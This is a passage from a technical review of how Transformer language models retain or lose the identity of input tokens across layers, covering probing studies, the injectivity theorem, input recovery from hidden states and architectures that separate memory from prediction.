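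Model families also differ in what the assembled word retains. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the separate states of two word pieces and tested whether a rotation could turn the sums into the states of the intact words. This worked well at most layers in Gemma 2 and Aya, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In the two Llama models, it worked moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after it, unless the model had processed both pieces together. All six models preserved information about whether a word has meaningful parts, but only some preserved its length in letters.

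There is good evidence that models in many families assemble a word from its tokens, but Feucht and colleagues measured the drop only in Llama models. The drop could well be weaker in other families, since some keep more of a word's form than others.

### Two kinds of loss in one average curve

A token's identity can become hard to read in the early layers because a word-level meaning replaces the last piece of a split word, and in the late layers because a prediction of the next token replaces whatever the position held. Kim gives an example of late replacement in an ordinary 12-layer Transformer, where the loss of a probe for the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12.

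An average over all tokens doesn't show whether the loss is concentrated in tokens that end a split word or name. Suppose that one token in five is of this kind, and that by layer 10 a probe identifies 10% of them and 95% of the rest. The average is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 95% = 78%. It could also be 78% if every token had become slightly harder to identify.

Early replacement may therefore explain part of the mid-depth dip that Rizwan and colleagues found, though they didn't separate whole words from fragments. It can hardly explain the 2019 curve, which covered only the 1,000 most frequent subwords, most of them probably whole words.

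The effect on a probe also depends on what it is trained to predict. Assembling a word from its pieces should hurt a probe that predicts the last piece, but help one that predicts the whole word's base form from the same state, as Li and Subramani's does. In English, their linear probe did improve in the early layers of OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, but not in those of Llama 3.1. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for spelling, warns that results at the last token may differ between single-token and multi-token words for this reason. A simple remedy would be to average whole words, first pieces and last pieces separately.

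### Which loss the objective explains

Next-word prediction explains the late loss directly, since the last layer's output has only the prediction role.

The training objective is a weaker explanation for the early loss. Next-word prediction rewards combining a word's tokens, because "northeastern" is a much better guide to what follows than its piece "astern". Once a state identifies the word, the pieces add little to the prediction, and a leftover trace of "astern" could even cause errors in later layers. But a masked model or a translation encoder also has to identify the words in its input, so both should combine tokens too. The need to combine them arises because the tokenizer splits words, and probably any objective that depends on meaning would lead a model to do it.

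Left-to-right attention does explain why the loss occurs at a word's last token. "Space" could be followed by "Needle" or "Jam", so a model can't identify the whole word until the last token. Later positions then attend to that token to retrieve the word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words and attend to the ends of multi-token words, alongside other heads that copy text token by token. The token-by-token heads need information about the individual tokens, so a left-to-right model may also keep that information, either in the lower layers or in a form that the probes of Feucht and colleagues can't read.

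With two-way attention, each piece of "northeastern" can use information from the others, so the model could combine them into the whole word at any piece's position. BERT's training also rewards the top layer for reproducing each target piece left visible in the input, so if the early layers lose a piece's identity, the layers near the output should partly recover it. Probing BERT separately at the first, middle and last pieces of split words would test both predictions.

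## Recovering the exact input from hidden states

A hidden state can still determine a token that linear probes fail to identify, as in the "northeastern" example. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the much stronger result that a left-to-right Transformer almost never loses any of its input.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

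A function is injective, or one-to-one, if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the function that takes a prompt to the final hidden state at its last token. With probability one over the random initial weights,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where s and s′ are any two prompts up to the model's maximum length, θ stands for the trained weights and r is the last-token state. In a left-to-right model, each position sees only the text up to that point, so every position is the last token of some prompt. The state at "were" in "The dogs were loud" therefore determines the whole text "The dogs were", including the token "were".

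The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, initial weights from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that around each point it equals a convergent power series. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, and all of them qualify. The proof has three steps:

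1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their states, ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², as a function of the weights. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. Find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out "zero everywhere". If the last tokens differ, let the network pass the embedding through unchanged. If the prompts differ earlier, make one attention head look almost entirely at the first difference. Random initial weights then separate the prompts with probability one, and because there are finitely many prompts, they separate all of them at once.
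3. Show that training preserves this. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but apart from exceptions with no volume it can't flatten the region. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps, and the chance of landing exactly on a collision stays zero.

It is possible to build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

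von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to each layer separately and to optimisers such as Adam. The extension leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision training, both of which are common. It also doesn't formally cover ReLU, the activation function of the original Transformer and presumably of the models that Voita and colleagues trained in 2019. Neither proof deals with masked models or translation encoders, although the main steps don't seem to depend on the direction of attention, so a similar theorem for them is likely.

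### Searching for collisions

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances in models from six families. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two states closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the smallest distances in four of the models.

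| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The increase with depth doesn't mean that tokens become easier to tell apart. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found a similar increase, which largely disappeared after an adjustment for the growing length of the state vectors. The closest pairs in the first layer are also probably prompts that end in the same token, because little context has reached the last position by then. The distance between them would then reflect differences in context.

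To isolate the effect of the last token, the team took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary entry to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B, across more than 343 billion pairs. In a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, they added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The average distance between the two closest continuations grew from 1.85 after the first layer to 4.64 after the last.

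They also tried to provoke collisions by ending 10,000 Wikipedia passages with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". The last layer's output is used only for prediction, so these states could all have been identical without harming the prediction. Yet the smallest distance between any two of them was 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama 3.1. Even the last layer's states keep traces of text that the prediction doesn't need, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the information bottleneck.

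### SipIt, step by step

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. Suppose someone has intercepted the three states for "The dogs were". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For the first position, pick a candidate token, run it through the model up to the chosen layer, and compare the result with the intercepted state.
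2. If the two agree within a small tolerance, accept the token. If not, try another one. Only "The" will match.
3. Keep "The" as known text and try candidates for the second position until "dogs" matches. Continue in the same way to "were".

SipIt needs at most T · |V| comparisons to recover T tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|, whereas trying every possible prompt would take |V|ᵀ. It usually needs far fewer than T · |V| because it uses the gradient to decide which tokens to try first. It puts a trial vector in place of the unknown embedding, moves that vector so that the resulting hidden state approaches the intercepted one, and starts with the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector.

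On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order worked but took 3,890 seconds. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the algorithm can't have relied on guessing plausible words. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, where it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

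SipIt still recovers the input if every error in the intercepted states is smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce after the same preceding text.

SipIt has an advantage over a probe because it identifies each token using the preceding text C, which a probe isn't given. It therefore tests the conditional quantity I(T; h | C) from the discussion of left-to-right models. SipIt doesn't recover a whole prompt from one state. The theorem implies this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

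### Recovering text from GPT-2 by optimisation

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover the input from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Like SipIt, their method goes position by position and adjusts a trial vector, but it tests real tokens only after the adjustment ends. It then runs the vocabulary entries nearest to the vector through the model and accepts the first one that reproduces the state. The table shows how often it recovered all ten tokens of a prompt taken from web text.

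| Maximum optimisation steps | Maximum candidates | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the larger number of candidates with raising the recovery rate from 66.9% to 97.5%, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84% of the prompts. The extra steps may therefore account for roughly half of the gain.

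Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The search caused these errors, since the hidden states remained distinct. When the method chose the right tokens, the recomputed states matched the originals with a total error of about 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong choice, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt, so the method can detect its own failures. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 to 30.6 seconds for the newer method. How much of a prompt can be recovered from the same hidden states therefore depends on the search method.

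### Why exact mutual information can't fall

If the map from inputs to states is one-to-one, a state leaves no uncertainty about the input X. For the state hₗ at any layer l,

I(X; hₗ) = H(X) − H(X | hₗ) = H(X) − 0 = H(X)

The exact mutual information between a hidden state and the input is the same at every layer, as is that between the state and the token at its position. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that this follows if different inputs never produce the same state, and the theorem shows that this condition holds for left-to-right models. Any decline measured with clusters, neighbours or probes must therefore be a decline in what a limited method can extract from the state.

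Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) had already illustrated this problem in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, using a single neuron that multiplies a number by a weight and applies the function tanh, which maps the result to between −1 and 1. To estimate how much information the output carried about the input, they sorted the outputs into 30 bins. As the weight grew, the estimate rose and then fell towards 1 bit, because nearly all outputs fell into the two end bins, which showed only whether the input was positive or negative. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the exact output still determines the input. With ReLU in place of tanh, the estimate didn't fall.

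Binning acts like noise on the activations that the network does not have. Saxe and colleagues also describe linear networks that compute the same function but give different estimates. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirm that one choice of bins can support the bottleneck theory while another contradicts it.

Goldfeld and colleagues show how much the estimated information depends on the size of the bins. In a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimates approached the exact value of 12 bits as the bins shrank. In a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, even two bins per neuron kept nearly all of 10,000 images apart at every layer. The clusters in the 2019 experiment avoid the problem seen in the larger network, but the estimate still depends on how many clusters are used, and it would never have fallen if every state had its own cluster.

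The estimates are still informative. When Goldfeld and colleagues built networks with a little noise in every layer, the exact mutual information did change during training, and it followed how tightly the states clustered. The decline in the 2019 curve is also best read as a change in how tightly the states cluster.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits. Its example is an intercepted message in a strong code. In the exact sense, the message contains all the information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decipher it, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

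The definition starts with a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about a token T, given a representation R, is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family achieves:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)]

Usable information is the amount by which the representation lowers that uncertainty:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, it is what a linear probe estimates. Processing can increase usable information, as deciphering a message does, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues also prove that samples give reliable estimates of it when the family is simple enough.

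A toy example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose a hidden state is a single number and two words occur in two contexts, with all four combinations equally likely.

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| "were" | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| "was" | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The four numbers are all different, so the exact information about the word is 1 bit. Splitting them into two bins at 1.5 gives 0 bits, since each bin holds one "were" and one "was". A linear probe with the usual logistic loss also gets 0 bits, because "were" has both the lowest and the highest number, and a score that only rises or only falls with the number doesn't help on average. A probe with a hidden layer can detect whether the number is near either end and gets the full bit. A reader who knows the context also gets the full bit by using a separate cut-off for each context, as SipIt in effect does.

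The example also suggests how the GPT-2 measurements fit with the probing results. Within one context, "was" and "were" are 1.0 apart, but "were" in context A is only 0.1 from "was" in context B. Possible continuations of one prompt can move further apart from layer to layer while context shifts the states by even more. The token would then become harder to identify with probes or clustering, but not with SipIt.

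### Rounding and noise

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their tests when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but the states in such a model can still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves in Llama 3 and Qwen models. The tested prompts stayed distinct at full precision and at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits a modest number of collisions appeared, mostly in the deeper layers.

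Even at ordinary precision, some long prompts must produce the same hidden state. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible states. This limits the recovery of a long text from a single state, but it matters much less for recovering the current token, which takes only about 17 bits to identify.

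A more serious worry is that the differences between states might be too small to play any part in the model's computation. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, provides some evidence against this. Bell added random noise to hidden states to try to hide the prompt while keeping the model's predictions usable, and none of 1,536 noise settings achieved even moderate success at both. If only tiny differences distinguished the prompts, a little noise should have hidden the prompts without harming the predictions much.

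The attacker in that test only had to pick the right prompt from a large set of candidates, which is easier than telling "were" from "was" in the same sentence. Fine distinctions between similar tokens may be more fragile. A program that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states recovered none when the states contained the kind of noise Bell found most protective.

### An outsider and the next layer

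Someone with the model's weights can try to recover an input token by running the model on different inputs until a hidden state matches. The next layer processes each state only once, with fixed weights, so it may still be unable to use a token that this search can recover.

An attention head that used the four numbers from the example directly as attention scores would treat two different words almost alike and the same word very differently. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so before the weights are scaled to sum to one, "was" in context B (1.1) would get about 1.1 times as much weight as "were" in context A (1.0), and "were" in context B (2.1) would get about three times as much. An outside observer could still identify the word from the number every time. A feed-forward network could separate the words with one neuron that responds below 1.05 and another that responds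 above 2.05, but only if training had produced such neurons.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose training a probe with exactly the same structure as a part of the model to measure what that part could extract. They built a probe like an attention head and used it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure per sentence. Yet none of BERT's own heads produced attention weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure. A head could use most of this information, but that doesn't mean any existing head does. Several heads might also use it together.

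The same comparison would suit token identity. An ordinary linear probe reads the whole state, while each head in the base Transformer computes its keys and queries in only 64 dimensions, an eighth of the state's 512. A small projection of the state can omit much of its information. For *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked models that process images whether a certain object was in a picture. Linear probes could read nearly every tested property of the scene from the hidden states, but from the two output scores for "yes" and "no" they could read little beyond whether the picture had added blur or noise.

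The effect of a training objective depends more on what the next layer can use from a hidden state than on what an outside observer can recover from it. The hidden state affects the loss only through what the rest of the model does with it. Training can therefore make a token easier or harder for later layers to use, but the loss does not directly reward erasing the token so completely that SipIt would fail.

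## Redesigned Transformers that separate memory from prediction or re-supply the token

If prediction pushes token information out of a hidden state, a change of architecture should be able to prevent it. A model can use separate hidden states for memory and prediction, or receive the token's identity again at every layer. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026, and both lowered the loss of left-to-right models. But most of these designs also add parameters or computation, so the lower loss doesn't prove that ordinary models had too little token information.

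### A second slot for every token

Monea and colleagues built a Transformer, SPS, that adds a placeholder after every token, so "The dogs were" becomes "The", a placeholder, "dogs", a placeholder, "were" and a placeholder. All placeholders start from the same learned vector, and they pass through the same layers as the tokens, with the same weights. The loss applies only at the placeholders, so the placeholder after "were" predicts the next word, "loud", and the vector at "were" no longer has to turn into that prediction.

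A restriction on attention keeps the roles mostly separate. Every slot can attend to all earlier token slots, but it can attend to placeholders only from the last 64 tokens. The state term of the training gradient, which comes from later losses, therefore goes mainly to the token slots, while the prediction term dominates at the placeholders. Token slots still receive some gradient from the immediate prediction because each placeholder draws on its own token slot.

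To check how the gradient divides in practice, the team measured the ratio

r(p, k) = ‖∇ₚℓᵢ₊ₖ‖ / ‖∇ₚℓᵢ‖

where p is a slot at step i, ℓᵢ is the loss at that step and ℓᵢ₊ₖ is the loss k tokens later. A high ratio means that later predictions have a large influence on how the slot develops. At every distance, the ratio was higher at the token slots of SPS than in an ordinary Transformer, and lower at the placeholders.

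The team trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. SPS had a lower loss at every size, by 0.042 nats per token at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is computed with natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.068 nats means the typical probability of the correct token rises by about 7%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

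### How much the separation contributes

SPS does 1.7 to 2 times as much computation per token as an ordinary Transformer, so the team trained two controls that also use placeholders. In Delayed State, the placeholders both make the predictions and serve as the long-range memory, as each slot does in an ordinary Transformer. In 2x Memory, every slot can attend to all earlier slots of both kinds. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

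| Parameters | Ordinary | Delayed State | 2x Memory | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.073 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.610 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.495 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.411 | 2.390 |

SPS beats both controls at every size. The comparison with 2x Memory is more informative, because that model could have learned to ignore old placeholders but didn't, and preventing attention to them improved the loss.

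The Delayed State results show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation. Delayed State's advantage over the ordinary model grows from 0.021 nats at the smallest size to 0.048 at the largest, while the further gain from separating the roles stays at about 0.02. Separation therefore accounts for half of the total gain in the smallest model but less than a third in the largest. Monea and colleagues expect the advantage of SPS to keep growing with scale, but in their results only the part shared with Delayed State grows.

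Part of the 0.02-nat difference may come from easier access to the token rather than from separation. In Delayed State, the long-range memory consists of slots that started as placeholders, so a distant position can find "were" only if attention has copied the word into the placeholder next to it. In SPS, the memory slot starts from the embedding of "were". The results for Reverse SPS, which also separates the roles but predicts at the token slot and keeps the placeholder as memory, are consistent with this explanation. It did worse than SPS at every window size and collapsed when the window was small.

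The advantage of SPS also shrinks when the ordinary model can use the same computation for more parameters or more text. At the smallest of four training budgets, the best ordinary model had a loss 0.045 nats below that of the best SPS model. The ordinary model's lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budget SPS had the lower loss by 0.005 nats. Nobody has measured token identity in these models, so their loss is the only evidence from them on whether the roles compete.

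### What each role keeps

Kim went further and gave each role its own weights. One stack of layers, the state tower, processes the text and supplies all the keys and values. The other, the prediction tower, attends to the state tower and predicts the next token. No other position attends to the prediction tower's states. In the Two-tower version, each prediction layer attends to the state layer at the same depth. In the Sequential version, every prediction layer attends to the top of the state tower, much as the decoder in a translation model attends to the encoder's output.

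Linear probes then tested what each tower holds, mainly whether the previous token could be read from it. At "were", for example, the correct answer was "dogs". Left-to-right models need this information to continue repeated phrases. If "Mount Passel" appeared earlier in a text and "Mount" comes up again, the model can find the position whose previous token was "Mount" and predict the token there, "Passel". In the separated models, heads in the state tower record the previous token, and heads in the prediction tower do most of the matching. Disabling the three main recording heads in the larger Sequential model raised the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair by 0.137 nats, compared with 0.010 for control heads.

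The table gives the probes' loss at the top layer. A lower loss means the token is easier to read from that layer. Guessing from only the current token and how often pairs of tokens occur would give a loss of about 5.24 on either task.

| Model | States | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Both roles | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| SPS | State | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| SPS | Prediction | 4.29 | 3.61 |
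| Two-tower | State | 2.93 | About 5 |
| Two-tower | Prediction | 4.35 | 3.52 |
| Sequential | State | 2.03 | About 5 |
| Sequential | Prediction | 4.45 | 3.51 |

In Sequential's state tower, a loss of 2.03 corresponds to a typical probability of 13% for the correct previous token. In its prediction tower, the loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, which lowered that probability from about 3% to 1%, while the next token became easier to read. The state tower never predicted the next token well. In the ordinary Transformer, the whole shift from the previous token to the next happens in the last two layers.

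These results isolate the effect of a layer's role better than any comparison between training objectives. The 2019 models differed in several ways at once, whereas here a single next-word loss trains both towers together on the same text. Yet one tower keeps the record of the preceding word and the other drops it. What a layer keeps therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses its output, and the training objective matters because it determines that use.

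The three state streams fit this account only roughly. Sequential has the clearest record in its top state, which every prediction layer reads. Two-tower has a weaker record, and only its last prediction layer reads the top state. In SPS, nothing reads the top state, yet its record is about as good as Two-tower's. Training apparently leaves some information in place when the objective rewards neither keeping nor removing it, as with the visible tokens in the last layer of a diffusion model.

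### The current token

The 2019 curves tracked the identity of the current token, not the previous one. The current token is there from the start, whereas attention has to bring in the previous token from the neighbouring position. Kim also probed for the current token, but the only result reported, in an appendix and without figures, is that it becomes harder to read with depth even in networks with random weights.

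Some of the fading in left-to-right models may therefore occur without training. Even layers with random weights add their output to the residual stream, which makes the original embedding a smaller part of the sum. Training must still contribute, since Li and Subramani found the base form of a word harder to read in later versions of a model than in earlier ones. It is unknown how much of the fading comes from training, or whether the state tower keeps the current token better than the prediction tower. Kim has released the models, so anyone could run the missing probes.

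Another experiment gives indirect evidence. The prediction tower normally starts from its own embedding of the current token, stored in a separate table. Kim trained a version of Sequential in which it starts from a placeholder instead, so information about "were" can reach it only through the top layer of the state tower. The loss was practically the same as the normal version's, at 2.805 compared with 2.803 with 92 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary tables), and 2.609 compared with 2.611 with 327 million.

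A state tower can carry the current token through all of its layers, in a form that the prediction layers can use, without measurably hurting performance. This suggests that depth alone doesn't make the token unusable. It doesn't show that an ordinary Transformer also keeps the token usable, because the states in its upper layers have to become predictions.

### Gains at equal cost

Unlike SPS, the smaller towers match an ordinary Transformer in both computation and parameters, apart from the vocabulary tables. The table compares their losses after 20 billion tokens of training.

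| Parameters outside the vocabulary tables | Ordinary | Two-tower | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 million | 3.306 | 3.301 | 3.232 |
| 27.3 million | 3.113 | 3.095 | 3.034 |
| 92 million | 2.865 | 2.838 | 2.801 |
| 327 million | 2.653 | 2.639 | 2.611 |

Extra computation can't explain these gains. Neither can extra vocabulary parameters, because the placeholder version of Sequential has the same total number of parameters as the ordinary model and still has a lower loss, by 0.060 nats at 92 million parameters and 0.044 nats at 327 million.

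Separating the roles explains only part of Sequential's lead, however. Two-tower separates them as fully but gains at most 0.027 nats, though this may understate the benefit of separation because each tower has only half the layers. Most of Sequential's lead comes from letting every prediction layer read the top of the state tower. Kim also trained a model whose prediction layers continue from the final state instead of starting from a clean vector, so that a single stream runs from bottom to top. At 92 million parameters, this model kept 0.039 nats of Sequential's 0.060-nat lead. The clean starting vector accounted for the other 0.021.

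The separated state isn't always a better memory. After further training on long texts, the 92-million-parameter Sequential found a five-digit key hidden in 8,000 tokens 81% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. At 32,000 tokens it found the key only 15% of the time, compared with 28% for the ordinary model, even though it had a lower loss than the ordinary model on texts that long.

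### A cheaper separation

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing resources that SPS needs. Its prediction stream produces no keys or values, so other positions cannot attend to it. The stream starts from the same learned vector at every position, shares the main network's weights and needs no extra memory when the model generates text. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the method lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867.

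Training with both streams from the start took 1.57 times as long as training an ordinary model. Because the streams share weights, the team could also train an ordinary model first and add the prediction stream later.

| Ordinary training before the switch | Loss | Training time | Difference from an ordinary model with equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.867 | 1.57 | −0.005 |
| 42.5% of the tokens | 2.869 | 1.33 | −0.012 |
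| 75% of the tokens | 2.876 | 1.14 | −0.013 |

Sharing the feed-forward computation between the streams cut training time to as little as 1.09 times that of an ordinary model, but also reduced the gain. When models were compared at equal numbers of arithmetic operations rather than equal training time, the version separated from the start was 0.006 nats worse than the ordinary model, and the late-switching versions were 0.005 to 0.009 nats better. This benefit is small, and the evidence for it comes from one model size and mostly from single training runs.

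Most of the gain arrived within about 15 billion tokens of the late switch. Such a quick gain fits better with the view that an ordinary model's states already hold most of what a separate prediction stream could use. If mixed roles had taught the network to discard information that predictions need, relearning to keep it might have taken longer.

### Feeding the token into every layer

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIDE* that two problems arise because a Transformer uses a token's vocabulary index only once, to look up its embedding at the input. Rare tokens get poorly trained embeddings, because training updates a token's embedding only when the token appears in the text. Tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", end up with nearly identical hidden states.

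Their design adds K further embedding tables, each with a row for every vocabulary entry. If v is the token at a position and h its state after the attention step, the layer computes

α = softmax(W n)

m = Σₖ αₖ Mₖ(v)

h′ = h + FFN(n) + m

where n is h after rescaling, Mₖ(v) is the rescaled row for v in table k, W is a small matrix learned for each layer, and FFN is the feed-forward network. At "were", every layer thus adds a mixture of K vectors that belong to "were" in any sentence, and the context only sets the proportions. One extra option in the mixture is a vector of zeros, which lets a layer switch the supply off.

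The lexical shortcuts of Emelin and colleagues gave translation models renewed access to the input word by reusing its existing embedding. Other designs store new vectors for each token. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, MemoryLLM replaces context-dependent feed-forward networks with a separate trained table of token vectors for each layer, and STEM replaces part of each feed-forward network with a table.

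### Are the differences between similar tokens lost?

Jaiswal and colleagues compared the states of paired tokens, using 150 template sentences that differed only in the token being compared. The pairs included "their" and "there", years such as 1847 and 1849, and names of drugs. In an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, the distance between the two states was close to zero in most layers and grew in the last few, though less for numbers. They argue that once the middle layers erase a distinction, it is "permanently lost to all subsequent computation".

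The conditional part of the claim is nearly right. As shown earlier, a position in a left-to-right model can't retrieve its own token from anywhere else, and can at best guess it from the preceding text. In these templates the same text precedes both tokens, so it gives no basis for guessing which one is present.

The measurements show that the middle layers had not erased the distinction between 1847 and 1849. If the two tokens had exactly the same state at layer 10, they would have the same state at every later layer, because nothing else that feeds into those layers differs. The distance between their states grew again near the top, so some difference must have survived the middle layers. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues predicts this, and the token swaps that Conti and colleagues made in BERT also suggest it.

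A raw distance close to zero is weak evidence of collapse because it doesn't account for the length of the vectors. That length tends to grow with depth, so the same relative difference gives a smaller raw distance in the lower layers.

The paper has a more careful argument about what a feed-forward network can do with similar states. Let δ be the distance between two states, C the distance that a task requires between the outputs, and L the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference. Then the error on at least one of the two tokens is no smaller than

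(C − Lδ) / 2

Suppose C is 1 and δ is 0.01. The error is at least 0.4 if L is 20, but if L is 100, the bound is zero and the network can separate the tokens perfectly. The argument therefore depends on the value of L in trained models, which Jaiswal and colleagues don't measure. The proof also leaves out the rescaling before the feed-forward network, which enlarges small differences between short vectors. At most, the bound shows that some distinctions are hard for the next layer to use.

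Another of their experiments suggests that the token stays usable for several layers, which is hard to reconcile with rapid erasure. In a trained model with 24 extra tables, they removed the supply of token identity at one layer at a time. Removing it at the first layer raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, and removing it at the second raised it by 8% to 13%. At each of the fifth to thirteenth layers, the increase was below about 2%, followed by a smaller peak at the fourteenth. They conclude that the token identity supplied early persists in the residual stream.

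### Where TIDE's gains come from

TIDE does improve the loss. With eight extra tables, a model with 1 billion parameters had a loss 0.704 nats lower on the rarest tenth of token types and 0.068 nats lower on the most common tenth. The rarest tokens thus became about twice as probable when they were correct. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose at every size:

| Base model | No extra tables | 8 tables | 24 tables |
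|---|---|---|---|
| 750 million parameters | 59.7 | 60.7 | Not tested |
| 1 billion parameters | 61.4 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | 67.2 | 68.3 | Not tested |

At 1 billion parameters, about 60% of the gain with eight tables comes from one benchmark, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. The ordinary model's 61.7% is probably unusually low, since the smaller ordinary model scored 63.5%.

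The larger difficulty is that the tables add so many parameters. Each table holds 128,256 rows of 2,048 numbers, so eight tables add 2.1 billion parameters to a model of 1 billion, and 24 tables add 6.3 billion. The tables require little computation, although generating a token took 21% longer with 24 of them. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model of the same total size for comparison, or one that receives the same tables only at the input. Emelin and colleagues did compare their shortcuts with a control that had the same number of parameters.

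Extra storage explains several of the results at least as well as lost identity does. A poorly trained embedding still identifies its token but lacks information about the token's meaning and use, which the new tables can store. For the rare token "asynchronously", the nearest neighbours in the ordinary embedding table were mostly other adverbs, while some of the new tables also placed it near programming terms such as "callbacks". The last layer also used the tables less for common tokens, giving the zero option 89% of the weight for the most common tokens and 53% for the rarest. If every token's identity faded through the layers and the model needed to restore it, the model should use the tables for common tokens too.

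The paper attributes the rare-token gain to K tables giving each token K times as much gradient. But the total grows only because there are more rows to train. Each row still changes only when its token appears, which is no more often than with a single table. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the team trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates, so the size of the gradient matters less.

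It is also unclear how supplying the input token better would help with rare tokens in particular. The loss on the rarest group was nearly 8 nats, which suggests that the figures group positions by the token the model must predict. When a rare token first appears in a text, the model predicts it without using that token's rows in the new tables. Those rows could help when the token appears again, or the tables could improve the model's knowledge of the words that tend to come before the rare token.

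In Kim's placeholder experiment, a second embedding of the current token made no difference to the prediction tower, which is also evidence against a general shortage of token identity. But the models were smaller and the extra table supplied the token only at the start, so TIDE's repeated supply could still help. Training a model with all of TIDE's tables added only at the input would test whether the repetition matters. If that model did as well as TIDE, the benefit would come from what the tables store rather than from supplying the token again in the upper layers.
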